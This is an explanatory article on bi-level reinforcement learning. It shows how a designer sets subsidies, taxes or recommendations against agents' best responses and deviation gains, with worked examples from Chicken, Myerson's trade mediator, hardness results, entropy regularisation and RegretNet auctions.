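# Bi-level reinforcement learning: designing a policy against agents' best deviations

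## What is a deviation subproblem, and how does it sit inside a designer's problem?

Bi-level reinforcement learning deals with decisions in two layers. A designer fixes part of the situation that a group of agents will face, and each agent then learns whatever behaviour brings it the most reward. The designer might be a road authority that sets tolls, a government that chooses tax rates, or an app that recommends routes to drivers. The agents may be people, companies or programs. Researchers also call the designer the leader, principal, planner or mediator, depending on their field, and many call the agents followers.

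In ordinary optimisation, a single decision maker controls all the variables. Schmidt and Beck (2021), in *A Gentle and Incomplete Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, describe problems with two levels, where a decision maker has to anticipate someone else's optimal reaction. In one of their examples, an agency sets motorway tolls to raise revenue, and drivers then pick the route with the lowest total of time and tolls. If the agency raised a toll without accounting for detours, it would overestimate its revenue. In bi-level reinforcement learning, the reaction is harder to work out than a choice of route, because each agent has to learn how to act over many steps under uncertainty.

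### The problem that each agent solves

The usual model of one agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for every step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, so a reward that arrives two steps later is multiplied by γ².

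A policy π assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The value function V(s) is the expected total discounted reward if the agent starts in state s and follows π. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows π. A policy is optimal when, in every state, it picks an action with the highest Q-value under that same policy.

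Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph that matches the vocabulary of game theory to that of reinforcement learning, gives a small example. A corridor has three cells: left, middle and right. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell pays 1 and nothing else pays anything, and γ is 0.9. From the middle cell the agent should go right, and the value V of that cell satisfies

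V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V,

so V is about 0.976. The same reasoning gives about 0.857 for the left-hand cell. If the agent in the middle steps left first and then behaves sensibly, it can expect only about 0.79, and that is the Q-value of the mistake. Here the probabilities are known and a pencil is enough. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that find a good policy from experience, by trying actions and observing rewards, when nobody can write the probabilities down.

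With several agents, each agent's reward may depend on what the others do. If the others' policies are fixed, they become part of the environment, so the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process. An optimal policy in that process is called a best response. Garrido-Merchán stresses that this works only while the others' policies stay fixed. If all the agents learn at once, each agent's environment changes as the others learn, and the guarantees for a single learner no longer apply.

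### The response form

In the response form, the designer changes the agents' circumstances and takes whatever behaviour results:

$$\max_{x}\; F\bigl(x,\pi^*(x)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_i^*(x)\in\arg\max_{\pi_i} V_i(\pi_i;x)\ \text{ for every agent } i.$$

Here x is the designer's choice, such as a tax rate or a schedule of payments, and F is the designer's payoff. V_i(π_i; x) is the expected return of agent i when it follows policy π_i and the designer has chosen x. "arg max" means the set of policies with the highest return, so π_i*(x) is a best response to x, and π*(x) collects the best responses of all the agents. If the agents affect one another, each return also depends on the others' policies, and every agent has to best-respond to all the others at the same time. The designer can influence π* only by changing x.

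Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, study a version with side payments. The designer promises agent i a nonnegative extra reward x(i, s, a) for taking action a in state s. The designer's payoff is the value it gets from the agents' combined behaviour, minus a weighted cost of the payments. The agents don't interfere with one another, and only the designer's payoff links them.

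*Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer's choice x change the rewards, the transitions between states, and where agents start. It also adds a random context, so one designer can face a population with different preferences. In its tax example, a household's state is its wealth, and its actions are working hours and consumption. Value-added tax changes what consumption is worth to a household, income tax changes how fast wealth builds up, and the government wants the rates that give the highest social welfare once households have adjusted.

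A problem with one agent, one step and two actions is enough to show the structure. The agent earns 0 from action A and x − 1 from action B, where 1 is the agent's cost of doing B and x ≥ 0 is the subsidy it receives for it. If the agent chooses B, the designer earns 3 and pays the subsidy out of that.

The designer's payoff depends on which action the agent picks. If the subsidy x is below 1, the agent would lose money on action B, so it picks A, and the designer pays nothing and gets nothing. If x is above 1, the agent picks B and the designer keeps 3 − x, which is less than 2 and falls as the subsidy grows. At x = 1 the agent earns 0 from either action. If it breaks the tie by picking B, the designer keeps 3 − 1 = 2, which is more than any other subsidy gives, so x = 1 is the best subsidy.

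The result depends on that proviso. Suppose the indifferent agent picks A. Then x = 1 is worth 0 to the designer, x = 1.01 is worth 1.99 and x = 1.001 is worth 1.999. There is no best subsidy, because the designer can always do better by choosing one closer to 1, but still above it. A Stackelberg equilibrium is called strong when ties go in the designer's favour and weak when they go against it. Wei and colleagues solve for the strong kind, which suits agents who will do what the designer prefers when they are indifferent. A designer who doubts this can pay 1.01 and lose a cent. Thoma and colleagues avoid ties with entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for randomness to the agent's objective and makes its best response unique.

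In problems of this kind, the designer's optimum often lies where the agent is indifferent between two replies. In an example of Garrido-Merchán's, a designer commits in advance to playing its first action with probability p. Its payoff is 3 + p if the agent gives the reply the designer likes, which the agent prefers only while p is below one half. So the designer sets p to exactly one half, where the agent is indifferent, and earns 3.5 if the agent still gives that reply, compared with 2 if both sides had moved at the same time. If p goes any higher, the agent switches replies and the designer's payoff drops to about 1.5.

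### The deviation form

In the other version the game's payoffs stay as they are, and the designer prescribes behaviour. The prescription is worth something only if the agents want to follow it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_i U_i(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{\pi_i'}\,U_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-U_i(\pi)\;\le\;\varepsilon\ \text{ for every agent } i.$$

Here π is the set of policies that the designer recommends, one for each agent, and U_i(π) is what agent i earns when everyone complies. The sum of these earnings is the total welfare, which a designer could replace with another goal. The recommended policies of everyone except agent i are π_{-i}, and π_i′ is any policy that agent i might use instead of its recommended one. The tolerance ε is the largest gain from deviating that the designer will accept.

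The left-hand side of the constraint is agent i's deviation gain, which is what it earns from its best deviation minus what it earns by complying. The gain is never negative, because complying is one of the agent's options. When every agent's gain is zero, the recommendation is a Nash equilibrium, so no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

Computing that gain requires finding the best π_i′, and this is the deviation subproblem. When the other agents' policies are fixed at the recommended ones, agent i faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so the deviation subproblem is a standard reinforcement-learning problem. Each agent has its own subproblem, and all of them change whenever the designer changes the recommendation. *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games* (Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) uses this form for games that unfold over time,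 such as a stylised motorway where 15 or 30 drivers choose when to change lanes. It looks for recommendations that produce high total welfare and give agents little reason to disobey.

The game of Chicken shows why the constraint matters. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare. In each cell the row driver's payoff comes first.

| | Column driver swerves | Column driver dares |
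|---|---|---|
| **Row driver swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Row driver dares** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the designer recommends that both drivers swerve. Each earns 2, for a total welfare of 4. But a driver who expects the other to swerve can earn 3 by daring, so each driver has a deviation gain of 1. Now suppose the designer recommends that the row driver swerve and the column driver dare. Total welfare is again 4. The row driver earns 1 and would earn 0 by daring, while the column driver earns 3 and would earn 2 by swerving, so both deviation gains are zero. A designer that looked only at total welfare would have no reason to prefer either recommendation, and might pick the one that drivers would gain by deviating from.

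The stable recommendation favours one driver, but the designer could flip a coin to decide who swerves. This gives each driver 2 on average, and neither has a reason to disobey once the coin has landed. Randomising can also raise the total. Garrido-Merchán uses a Chicken game with different payoffs: 6 each if both swerve, 7 and 2 if one dares, and 0 each for a crash. Half the time, a mediator recommends that both swerve. The other half, it picks one driver at random to dare and the other to swerve. It tells each driver only their own recommendation. Neither driver can then gain by disobeying, and total welfare averages 10.5, while no Nash equilibrium of that game gives more than 9.33.

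This scheme works only if each driver's instruction is kept secret from the other. A driver told to swerve who learned that the other had been told the same would dare instead, and get 7 rather than 6. Guresti and colleagues restrict themselves to public recommendations without randomness, so they don't need to keep messages private, but they also can't use schemes like this one.

The response form and the deviation form are closely related. Wei and colleagues rewrite their subsidy problem so that the designer chooses the payments and the agents' policies together, under the constraint that the gap between the agents' total return and the best they could achieve is zero. That gap is the same kind of quantity as a deviation gain. In practice, a designer who can change payoffs usually works in the response form, while one who can only advise needs the deviation form.

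### When agents know things that the designer doesn't

So far we have assumed that the designer knows what every agent wants, but often it doesn't. An agent's private information, such as its preferences or destination, is called its type. A designer who needs to know the types has to ask the agents, which gives them a new way to deviate by lying.

Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), describes a mediator who collects private reports from all agents and then recommends an action to each. The mediator's plan is incentive compatible if it is an equilibrium for all agents to be honest and obedient, meaning that no agent gains by misreporting its type or disobeying its recommendation. The plan is individually rational if no agent gains by refusing to take part.

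Lying and disobeying have to be tested together, and Chicken can show why. Guresti and colleagues make each driver either risk-averse or risk-taking. The payoffs in the table above are for risk-averse drivers. A risk-taking driver who dares gets 3 if the other swerves and 1 if the other dares. If it swerves, it gets 1 if the other swerves and 0 if the other dares, so daring is better whatever the other driver does.

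Under a sensible-looking plan for a single round, risk-takers are told to dare, and a risk-averse driver who meets a risk-taker is told to swerve. If both are risk-averse, the row driver is told to swerve and the column driver to dare. Every recommendation is an equilibrium if the reports are true. Suppose a risk-averse row driver thinks the other driver is equally likely to be of either type. If it reports its type honestly, it always swerves while the other driver dares, and earns 1.

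If it claims to be a risk-taker and then obeys, it earns 3 against a risk-averse driver, who swerves, and 0 against a risk-taker, because both dare. That averages 1.5, a gain of 0.5. But it can also lie and then ignore the advice against a risk-taker, swerving to earn 1 instead of 0. This raises the average to 2 and the gain to 1. A designer who checked only for lies by otherwise obedient drivers would find half of that gain. Letting the column driver swerve when both drivers are risk-averse wouldn't help, because the column driver would then have the same incentive to deviate.

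Guresti and colleagues therefore fold both kinds of cheating into one constraint:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Bigl[\max_{\pi_i',\,\theta_i'} U_i\bigl(\pi_i',M_{-i}(\theta_i',\theta_{-i}),\theta_i\bigr)-U_i\bigl(M(\theta),\theta_i\bigr)\Bigr]\le\varepsilon_1.$$

θ is the list of everyone's true types, θ_i′ is the type that agent i claims to have, and M is the mechanism, a function that takes reported types and returns a policy for each agent. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over the possible types. The agent chooses its lie and its behaviour jointly, while the others receive policies that the lie has already shaped. Since the maximum sits inside the average, the formula credits the deviator with the best lie for each combination of types, even though in reality it would have to lie before it knew the other types. That makes the test stricter than it strictly needs to be, which is the safer direction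 to err in.

Individual rationality gets a similar constraint, in which the agent doesn't report its type and best-responds to the policies the mechanism gives the others in its absence. What the agent can earn by opting out depends heavily on those policies. In Chicken, if the other driver swerves whenever somebody opts out, the absentee can dare and earn 3. If the other driver dares, a risk-averse absentee can get no more than 1, which is also its worst payoff under the plan.

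These constraints usually reduce what a designer can achieve, and Myerson calculates the loss in a small example. A seller values an object at 0 or 80 dollars, a buyer values it at 20 or 100, and each value is equally likely. A mediator proposes a trade whenever the buyer values the object more, at a price halfway between the two reported values. A seller whose true value is 0 expects a profit of 30 dollars if he reports it honestly. If he claims 80, he trades only with a buyer who values the object at 100, but the price is 90, so he expects 45. His deviation gain is 15 dollars, so the plan violates the constraints.

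To remove the temptation to lie, the mediator moves the price in favour of whichever side is keener to trade. When that is the seller, the price rises from 10 to 20 dollars. It can't go higher, because a buyer who values the object at 20 would walk away. The mediator also lets trades between a keen and a reluctant party go through only five times in six. The keen seller now earns 33.33 dollars on average whether honest or lying, so lying gains nothing. However, with probability one in twelve, a sale that would have benefited both sides doesn't happen.

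### Where the idea comes from

Von Stackelberg's *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011), first published in German in 1934, describes a market in which a leading firm moves first and the other firms move after it. The response form has the same structure and is named after von Stackelberg.

The deviation form comes more from the economics of principals and agents, in which one party depends on others who know things it can't observe or take actions it can't monitor. *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems* (Myerson, 1982) treated both difficulties together. The revelation principle makes the approach workable, because it lets a designer consider only mechanisms that reward honesty and obedience without giving up anything in principle. For any equilibrium of any institution, however complicated, a mediator could ask people for their true information, work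 out the lies they would have told and the actions they would have ended up taking, and recommend those actions directly. This holds even for an equilibrium where everyone lies and disobeys. Anyone who gained by lying to this mediator or disobeying it would also have gained by changing their strategy in the original institution, which an equilibrium rules out.

For a long time economists derived such mechanisms by hand, for whole classes of problems at once. *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) proposed having a computer create a mechanism for each particular setting, an approach now known as automated mechanism design. The paper also showed that, without side payments, finding the best deterministic mechanism is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every instance efficiently. The problem becomes tractable if the mechanism can randomise. Because each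 mechanism is specific to its setting, the computation must be repeated for each new setting.

Bi-level reinforcement learning extends the same approach to games that unfold over time. Myerson could calculate in one line what his seller earns from each lie. Nobody has such a formula for the motorway that Guresti and colleagues study. They assume only a simulator of the game, so they have to use simulated play to estimate both the welfare of a recommendation and the profit from disobeying it.

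## Why is the nested problem hard and expensive?

Whenever the designer changes its choice, the agents' best responses change too, and the algorithm has to find them again. Most of the computation comes from this repetition. The rest arises because best responses can switch suddenly, which makes the designer's payoff jump.

### Counting the training runs

Suppose a designer in the deviation form has ten agents, each of whom can report one of three types. For any one list of true types, each report that an agent could make gives a separate deviation subproblem, as Guresti and colleagues point out, so there are 30 subproblems. The designer can't skip the honest reports, because an agent who reports honestly may still disobey. Each agent could also refuse to take part, which adds 10 more.

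So checking one version of the mechanism on one list of types takes 40 training runs. If the designer repeats this check at each of 10,000 updates, it takes 400,000 runs, or about nine months on one machine at one minute per run.

The 40 runs needed for each list of types grow slowly with the number of agents, because the constraints cover only one agent deviating at a time. But the number of possible lists grows exponentially. Ten agents with three types each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible lists, so an exact average over them would take about 2.4 million runs per update. The figure of 400,000 is for a designer who samples only one list per update.

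In the response form, a deviation isn't a separate thing to check, so each agent has only one problem to solve. The cost then depends on how accurately the agents have to solve it. Thoma and colleagues analyse this for their algorithm, Hyper Policy Gradient Descent (HPGD). At each outer step, HPGD draws one agent at random, lets it train, estimates the hypergradient from its observed behaviour, and moves the designer's choice x a little. Their theorem bounds the average squared size of the designer's gradient after T outer steps by a quantity of order

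$$\frac{1}{\alpha T}+\delta+\alpha .$$

Here α is the size of each step and δ is the error in the agents' policies. The first term shrinks as the designer moves further from its starting point, and the last comes from noise in the gradient estimates. Setting α to about 1/√T best balances these two terms and leaves an error of about 1/√T. Reaching an error e therefore takes about e⁻² outer steps.

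Inside each outer step, the agent trains by soft Q-learning, which updates its estimates of the Q-values after every observed move and includes an entropy bonus. Thoma and colleagues' summary of their results puts this at about e⁻¹ steps. If the designer also controls how the agents are trained, the figure falls to order log(1/e). For e = 0.01, with all constants left out:

| | Outer steps | Inner steps for each outer step | Product |
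|---|---|---|---|
| Agents train as they like | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Designer controls the training | 10,000 | about 5 | about 50,000 |

The designer can save steps by stopping most training runs early. Suppose halving the agent's squared error k times takes k × 2ᵏ steps, and the designer wants seven halvings. Each full run takes 7 × 128 = 896 steps. The designer can instead stop each run after k halvings with probability proportional to 2⁻ᵏ, and give the rare long runs a correspondingly large weight. The factors 2ᵏ and 2⁻ᵏ cancel, so a run takes only about 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 steps on average. The estimate is just as accurate on average, but noisier. This option suits designers who simulate their agents, since a government can't tell households when to stop learning.

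These figures are rough even as orders of magnitude. In the theorem, the policy error δ enters unsquared, so δ has to be about as small as e. Soft Q-learning then needs about e⁻² steps, which would raise the first product to 100 million. The smaller figure comes from a standard refinement in which the error is squared. In the version where the designer controls the training, the detailed result is the square of the logarithm, about 21 for e = 0.01.

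The missing constants matter more. The bound on the number of soft Q-learning steps contains the square of the factor 1/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, which Thoma and colleagues use in a grid-world experiment, this squared factor alone multiplies the bound by 100 million. Even when an agent knows all the transition probabilities and can sweep through every state, each sweep shrinks the error only by a factor of γ. The number of sweeps grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy, but with γ = 0.99 a hundredfold reduction in error still takes about 460 sweeps.

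Papers also define the error differently. Thoma and colleagues' table requires the squared gradient to be at most δ², so the e⁻² above appears there as δ⁻⁴. Setting δ = 0.01 gives 100 million outer steps, but it also requires a gradient ten times smaller than in the example. The same table includes an earlier method whose error is the distance from the best possible payoff, which makes sense only because that method assumes a convex problem.

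*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) uses separate accuracies for the two levels, δ for the agent's problem and ε for the designer's. Its method takes δ⁻⁶ε⁻² samples in total, up to logarithmic factors, or ε⁻⁸ when δ = ε. This total counts samples over both levels, and the agents must also satisfy constraints, so it does not show that the method is far slower than HPGD.

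### The designer's payoff can jump

In the subsidy example, the agent takes the action that the designer wants only if the subsidy x covers its cost of 1, and the designer then keeps 3 − x. Plotted against the subsidy, the designer's payoff looks like this:

```
payoff
 2.00 |                    ***
 1.75 |                       *****
 1.50 |                            *****
 1.25 |                                 *****
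 1.00 |                                      ***
 0.75 |
 0.50 |
 0.25 |
 0.00 |********************
      +-----------------------------------------
       0                   1                   2
                       subsidy x
```

The designer's payoff is flat for offers below 1. Raising the offer from 0.5 to 0.51 changes nothing, so a gradient method has no slope to follow toward the payoff of 2 available at a higher offer. Above 1, the payoff rises as the offer falls, so the method lowers the offer. This helps until the offer drops below 1 and the payoff falls abruptly.

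The agent's best return is 0 for x below 1 and x − 1 above, so it has a kink at x = 1 but no jump. It is a maximum over policies, and such a maximum changes gradually even when the best policy switches. A deviation gain also changes gradually if the recommended policies vary smoothly, so the jumps are mainly a problem for the response form.

The agent's problem is also awkward to optimise because its expected return need not be concave in its policy. Suppose an agent makes two decisions in a row and earns 1 if both are correct and 0 otherwise. If it chooses correctly with probabilities p and q, its expected return is pq. This is 1 at p = q = 1 and 0 at p = q = 0, but only ¼ at the midpoint, where a concave function would be at least ½. At p = q = 0, the agent gains nothing by changing only one decision, so the gradient is zero and a learner that follows it can get stuck.

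For a single agent, this is less serious than it sounds, because the problem becomes a linear program if its variables are the frequencies with which the agent visits each state and takes each action. Müller and Cayci (2024) use this fact in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. The agent's problem is solvable, but a designer can't assume the convexity that many standard bi-level methods rely on.

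### Who breaks the ties?

The strong and weak Stackelberg equilibria correspond to an optimistic and a pessimistic rule for how an agent chooses among tied best responses:

$$\text{optimistic: }\ \max_x\ \max_{\pi\in BR(x)} F(x,\pi)\qquad\qquad \text{pessimistic: }\ \sup_x\ \min_{\pi\in BR(x)} F(x,\pi).$$

BR(x) is the set of best responses to x. The second formula has a supremum instead of a maximum because a best choice may not exist. In the subsidy example, the pessimistic designer loses at most a negligible amount from not having a best choice.

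Ties can do more harm than this. Suppose there is a third action, C, which costs the agent 1, as B does, but is worthless to the designer. The designer can't tell B from C and has to pay the subsidy for both. The agent is then indifferent between B and C at every subsidy, so an extra cent doesn't break the tie. The optimistic designer still expects to earn 2. The pessimistic designer expects the agent to take the subsidy and do C, so it offers no subsidy and earns 0. Whether the scheme is worth running depends on the tie-breaking rule, so a designer should check which rule a paper assumes before trusting its optimum.

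### What theorists have proved about hardness

Theorists have mostly studied a version in which the designer is itself a player and commits to a strategy before the agent moves. With two players and a table of payoffs, the best commitment is easy to compute. For each possible reply by the agent, the designer solves a linear program to find its best commitment among those that make that reply optimal for the agent, then keeps the best of the results. Garrido-Merchán notes that the problem becomes NP-hard once the agent may be one of several types, or once there are three or more players.

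The problem is harder when the two sides' interests only partly conflict. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, committing first gives the same result as a Nash equilibrium, and good algorithms exist even for some very large games. Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2019) showed in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria of Large General-Sum Games* that the structure those algorithms rely on is not generally enough to compute the best commitment efficiently when interests partly conflict, although it is enough in some natural classes of games.

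The closest results to reinforcement learning are about stochastic games, in which the players' actions also determine the next state. Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, proved that finding the best commitment is NP-hard if the designer's policy depends only on the current state or on a fixed number of past steps. The proof turns the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, into a game. The game starts at a random clause, and the designer earns 1 only by committing to how it will act later, in the state for one of that clause's variables. A memoryless designer has to act the same way in that state whichever clause the game started from, so it can earn 1 from every clause only if a single assignment satisfies them all. Finding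 the best commitment therefore solves the satisfiability problem.

A designer that remembers everything avoids this difficulty by treating each clause separately. For that case, Letchford and colleagues use the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit. The agent can take a fixed loss or enter a lottery over items. For any item, the designer can threaten a punishment that makes the agent accept a loss equal to the item's weight, and the designer then collects the item's value. If the threatened items weigh too much in total, the agent takes the fixed loss instead. Choosing the best set of threats amounts to solving the knapsack problem, so this case is NP-hard too.

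Their proof for the designer with full memory assumes that it can't send signals during play, and signals can matter a great deal. In one of their games, the agent can stop at once, which gives it 1 and the designer nothing, or continue to a second state where each player has two actions. One matching pair of actions gives the designer 2 and the agent almost nothing, the other gives the designer nothing and the agent 2, and any mismatch gives both nothing. If the designer plays each pair about half the time and announces which one it will play, the agent expects slightly more than 1 and continues, so the designer earns about 1. Without announcements, the agent has to guess. If the designer favours the pair it likes strongly enough for the agent to match it, the agent expects almost nothing from continuing and stops at the start. If the designer favours that pair less strongly, the agent won't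 match it, so the designer earns 0 in both cases.

Letchford and colleagues adapt an existing algorithm to compute a good approximation for a designer with full memory and signals. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022) describes that algorithm as polynomial-time. It also notes that the hardness results for stochastic games don't carry over to the narrower problem of a single game repeated a fixed number of times.

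*Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (2015) proves that the problem is NP-hard for games with simultaneous moves even without random events, and even when ties are broken in the leader's favour. The closest result to a subsidy is in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024), where the leader can also promise payments that depend on the outcome. Some versions of that problem have efficient algorithms and others are NP-hard. If the leader can also send signals, the best commitment can be computed efficiently for any number of players.

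These hardness results are consistent with the modest step counts for HPGD. Finding the best commitment is NP-hard in the worst case, but HPGD guarantees only a point where the designer's gradient is small, and such a point can be far from the best.

### Entropy regularisation

The usual remedy for ties and jumps is to add the bonus for randomness to the agent's objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\bigl(r(s_t,a_t)+\tau H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\bigr)\Bigr],\qquad H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

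The entropy H is 0 if the agent always picks the same action, and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of actions, if it picks all of them equally often. The strength τ sets how much the bonus counts. The unique best response is then

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\bigl(Q_\tau^*(s,a)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_{b}\exp\bigl(Q_\tau^*(s,b)/\tau\bigr)}.$$

Q*_τ is the optimal Q-function when the bonuses count as reward. The policy has the softmax, or Boltzmann, form with temperature τ. When τ is high, the agent chooses almost at random, and when τ is low, it nearly always takes the best action. Every action keeps some probability, and the probabilities change smoothly with the designer's choice of x, so the designer's objective has a gradient everywhere.

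In the original subsidy example, the agent now chooses B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(x−1)/τ)), and the designer's payoff is 3 − x times that probability:

| Strength τ | Payoff at x = 0.9 | Payoff at x = 1 | Payoff at x = 1.1 | Best subsidy | Payoff there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 1.62 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 1.05 | 1.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 1.01 | 1.99 |

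The jump is now a slope, and the best subsidy is a bit above the point where the jump was, so that the agent rarely chooses action A. If the real agent never randomises, the extra subsidy is an overpayment, but it also protects the designer if the agent breaks ties in favour of A.

At x = 1 the payoff is 1.00 for every τ, halfway between the pessimistic 0 and the optimistic 2. Müller and Cayci prove that as τ goes to 0, the entropy-regularised policy approaches the most random of the optimal policies, in a sense they make precise, so regularisation doesn't break ties in anyone's favour. With the indistinguishable action C, the agent would split evenly between B and C, and the designer's best payoff would approach 0.5 instead of 2 or 0.

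The remedy makes the agent act suboptimally under its original reward, but the agent loses at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ), where |A| is the number of actions. This is because the regularised policy is at least as good as the truly optimal one once the bonuses are counted, and the bonuses can't add up to more than that amount. The bound shrinks in proportion to τ. In the grid world of Thoma and colleagues, with four actions, γ = 0.99 and τ between 0.001 and 0.005, the bound is between 0.14 and 0.69, while the reward for reaching the goal is 1.

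Müller and Cayci show that the true loss eventually shrinks much faster, roughly like e^(−Δ/τ), and that no better exponent is possible. The positive number Δ depends on the problem, and in the subsidy example it is the gap between the agent's two actions. At x = 1.1 the gap is 0.1, and the agent's expected loss is 0.027 for τ = 0.1 and 0.0000045 for τ = 0.01.

A designer can't count on that speed, because the best choices tend to leave the agent nearly indifferent, where the gap is close to 0. In the table, the designer's shortfall from 2 is about 0.38, 0.06 and 0.009 as τ falls tenfold each time, so it shrinks a little more slowly than τ.

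The original problem returns when τ is very small. At x = 1, the slope of the designer's payoff is 4.5 for τ = 0.1 and 49.5 for τ = 0.01, while further away the curve is nearly flat. With τ = 0.1 and no subsidy, the slope is about 0.0013 and its square is less than two millionths, well below a target of e = 0.01. A designer who offers no subsidy and earns almost nothing would therefore satisfy HPGD's guarantee.

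The constants in HPGD's error bound also grow as τ shrinks. They include the inverse of the smallest probability that the agent gives to any action, and the proof's only upper bound on this inverse grows exponentially in 1/τ. Thoma and colleagues ran HPGD at τ = 0.001 and it still found useful penalties, so the error bound is much too cautious to give practical guidance on how small τ should be.

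Saxena and Aggarwal handle ties between best responses differently. Their agents must satisfy constraints, such as a safety limit, so the set of best responses may contain many policies and change abruptly with the designer's choice. They define the designer's objective as its average payoff against whatever policy a fixed learning algorithm returns, so the best response need not be unique. The result holds for agents who learn with that algorithm, but agents who learn differently may settle on another policy.

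## How can deviation gains be built into the designer's training loss?

In the deviation form, the designer has to keep every agent's deviation gain small. One way is to subtract each agent's gain, multiplied by a penalty weight, from the designer's objective and train the mechanism on the result by gradient descent. Each update then needs an estimate of the gain and a direction in which to change the mechanism to reduce it. Researchers first did this for auctions, where the only deviation is a false bid and a short search can usually find a profitable one. In a game that unfolds over time, a deviation is a whole policy, so the search becomes a reinforcement-learning problem.

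### Auctions, where the deviation is a lie

In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017), Dütting, Feng and colleagues trained neural networks to act as auctions in which several bidders compete for several items. The designer is a seller who wants to maximize revenue and knows the probability distribution of each bidder's values, but not the values themselves.

Their system, RegretNet, consists of two networks that both read the bids. The allocation network gives each bidder a probability of receiving each item, and keeps some probability for nobody receiving it. The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of what its expected items are worth according to its own bid. An honest bidder therefore never pays more than the items are worth to it, so individual rationality holds whatever the networks have learned. Honesty doesn't come for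 free in the same way, so RegretNet minimises this loss:

$$-\text{revenue}(w)+\sum_i\lambda_i R_i(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\Bigl(\sum_i R_i(w)\Bigr)^2 .$$

Here w denotes the networks' parameters, R_i is bidder i's deviation gain averaged over a sample of value lists, and λ_i is the penalty weight on that gain. An objective with weighted constraints added to it is called a Lagrangian. This one is an augmented Lagrangian because it also includes a squared term, with its own weight ρ.

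For each bidder in a batch of 128 value lists, the algorithm takes 25 steps of gradient ascent on the bid to search for the lie that gives that bidder the highest utility. It then holds the lies fixed and takes one step on w. If the search has reached a true maximum, holding the lies fixed still gives the correct gradient for w, because a small change in the lie has no first-order effect on the gain. After every 100 updates, each λ_i rises by ρ times the remaining gain. A full run makes 80 passes over 640,000 value lists, which takes 400,000 updates and 10 million search steps.

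The penalty weights have to rise because training with a small weight can favour an auction that invites lies. Suppose there is one object and one bidder, whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best honest auction is a fixed price of 0.5. Now suppose the seller still accepts any bid of at least 0.5 but charges the amount bid. An honest bidder with a value of 0.8 pays 0.8 instead of 0.5, so revenue appears to rise by 0.3. But the bidder could save 0.3 by bidding 0.5, so its deviation gain also rises by 0.3. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.4, the penalty is only 0.12, and training would favour the second auction. When λ is above 1, the penalty exceeds the extra revenue, so training would favour the fixed price. RegretNet's weights keep growing as long as any deviation gain remains, so the designer doesn't need to know this threshold in advance.

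The search can fail in the same example. Above 0.5, lowering the bid saves money, so gradient ascent moves down to 0.5 and finds the best lie. At 0.3, the bidder gets nothing, and a slightly different bid wouldn't change that, so the search stays there and reports no gain. For their final tests, Dütting and colleagues therefore started the search from 1,000 random bids and took 2,000 steps from each. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that even tests of this kind can miss most of the gain for several networks of this family.

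RegretNet came very close to the best possible revenue on problems where that revenue is known. For one bidder and two items with values between 0 and 1, the optimum is 0.550. RegretNet earned 0.554 with a measured deviation gain below 0.001, and it could exceed the optimum only because that gain isn't exactly zero. With two bidders and three items, the linear program of Conitzer and Sandholm took 69 hours on a coarse grid of five values per item and left a gain of 0.019. RegretNet took about 9 hours and again kept the gain below 0.001. With five bidders and ten items, where the best auction is unknown, it took under 13 hours.

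The loss isn't convex, so training isn't guaranteed to find the best auction. The outcome also depends on settings the designer must choose. According to *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022), the starting values of λ and ρ, and the speed at which ρ grows, control how RegretNet trades revenue against regret.

### Adding disobedience

*Data Market Design through Deep Learning* (Ravindranath, Jiang and Parkes, 2023) extended the method from auctions to the sale of information, where the seller recommends an action to each buyer. A bidder in an auction can only misreport, but a buyer of information can misreport its type, ignore the recommendation, or do both. In one of the paper's examples, a badly designed recommendation is right only 17% of the time, so a buyer who does the opposite is right 83% of the time. Each buyer acts once and has a few actions to choose from, so the best way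 to disobey has an exact formula, and only the best misreport requires a search.

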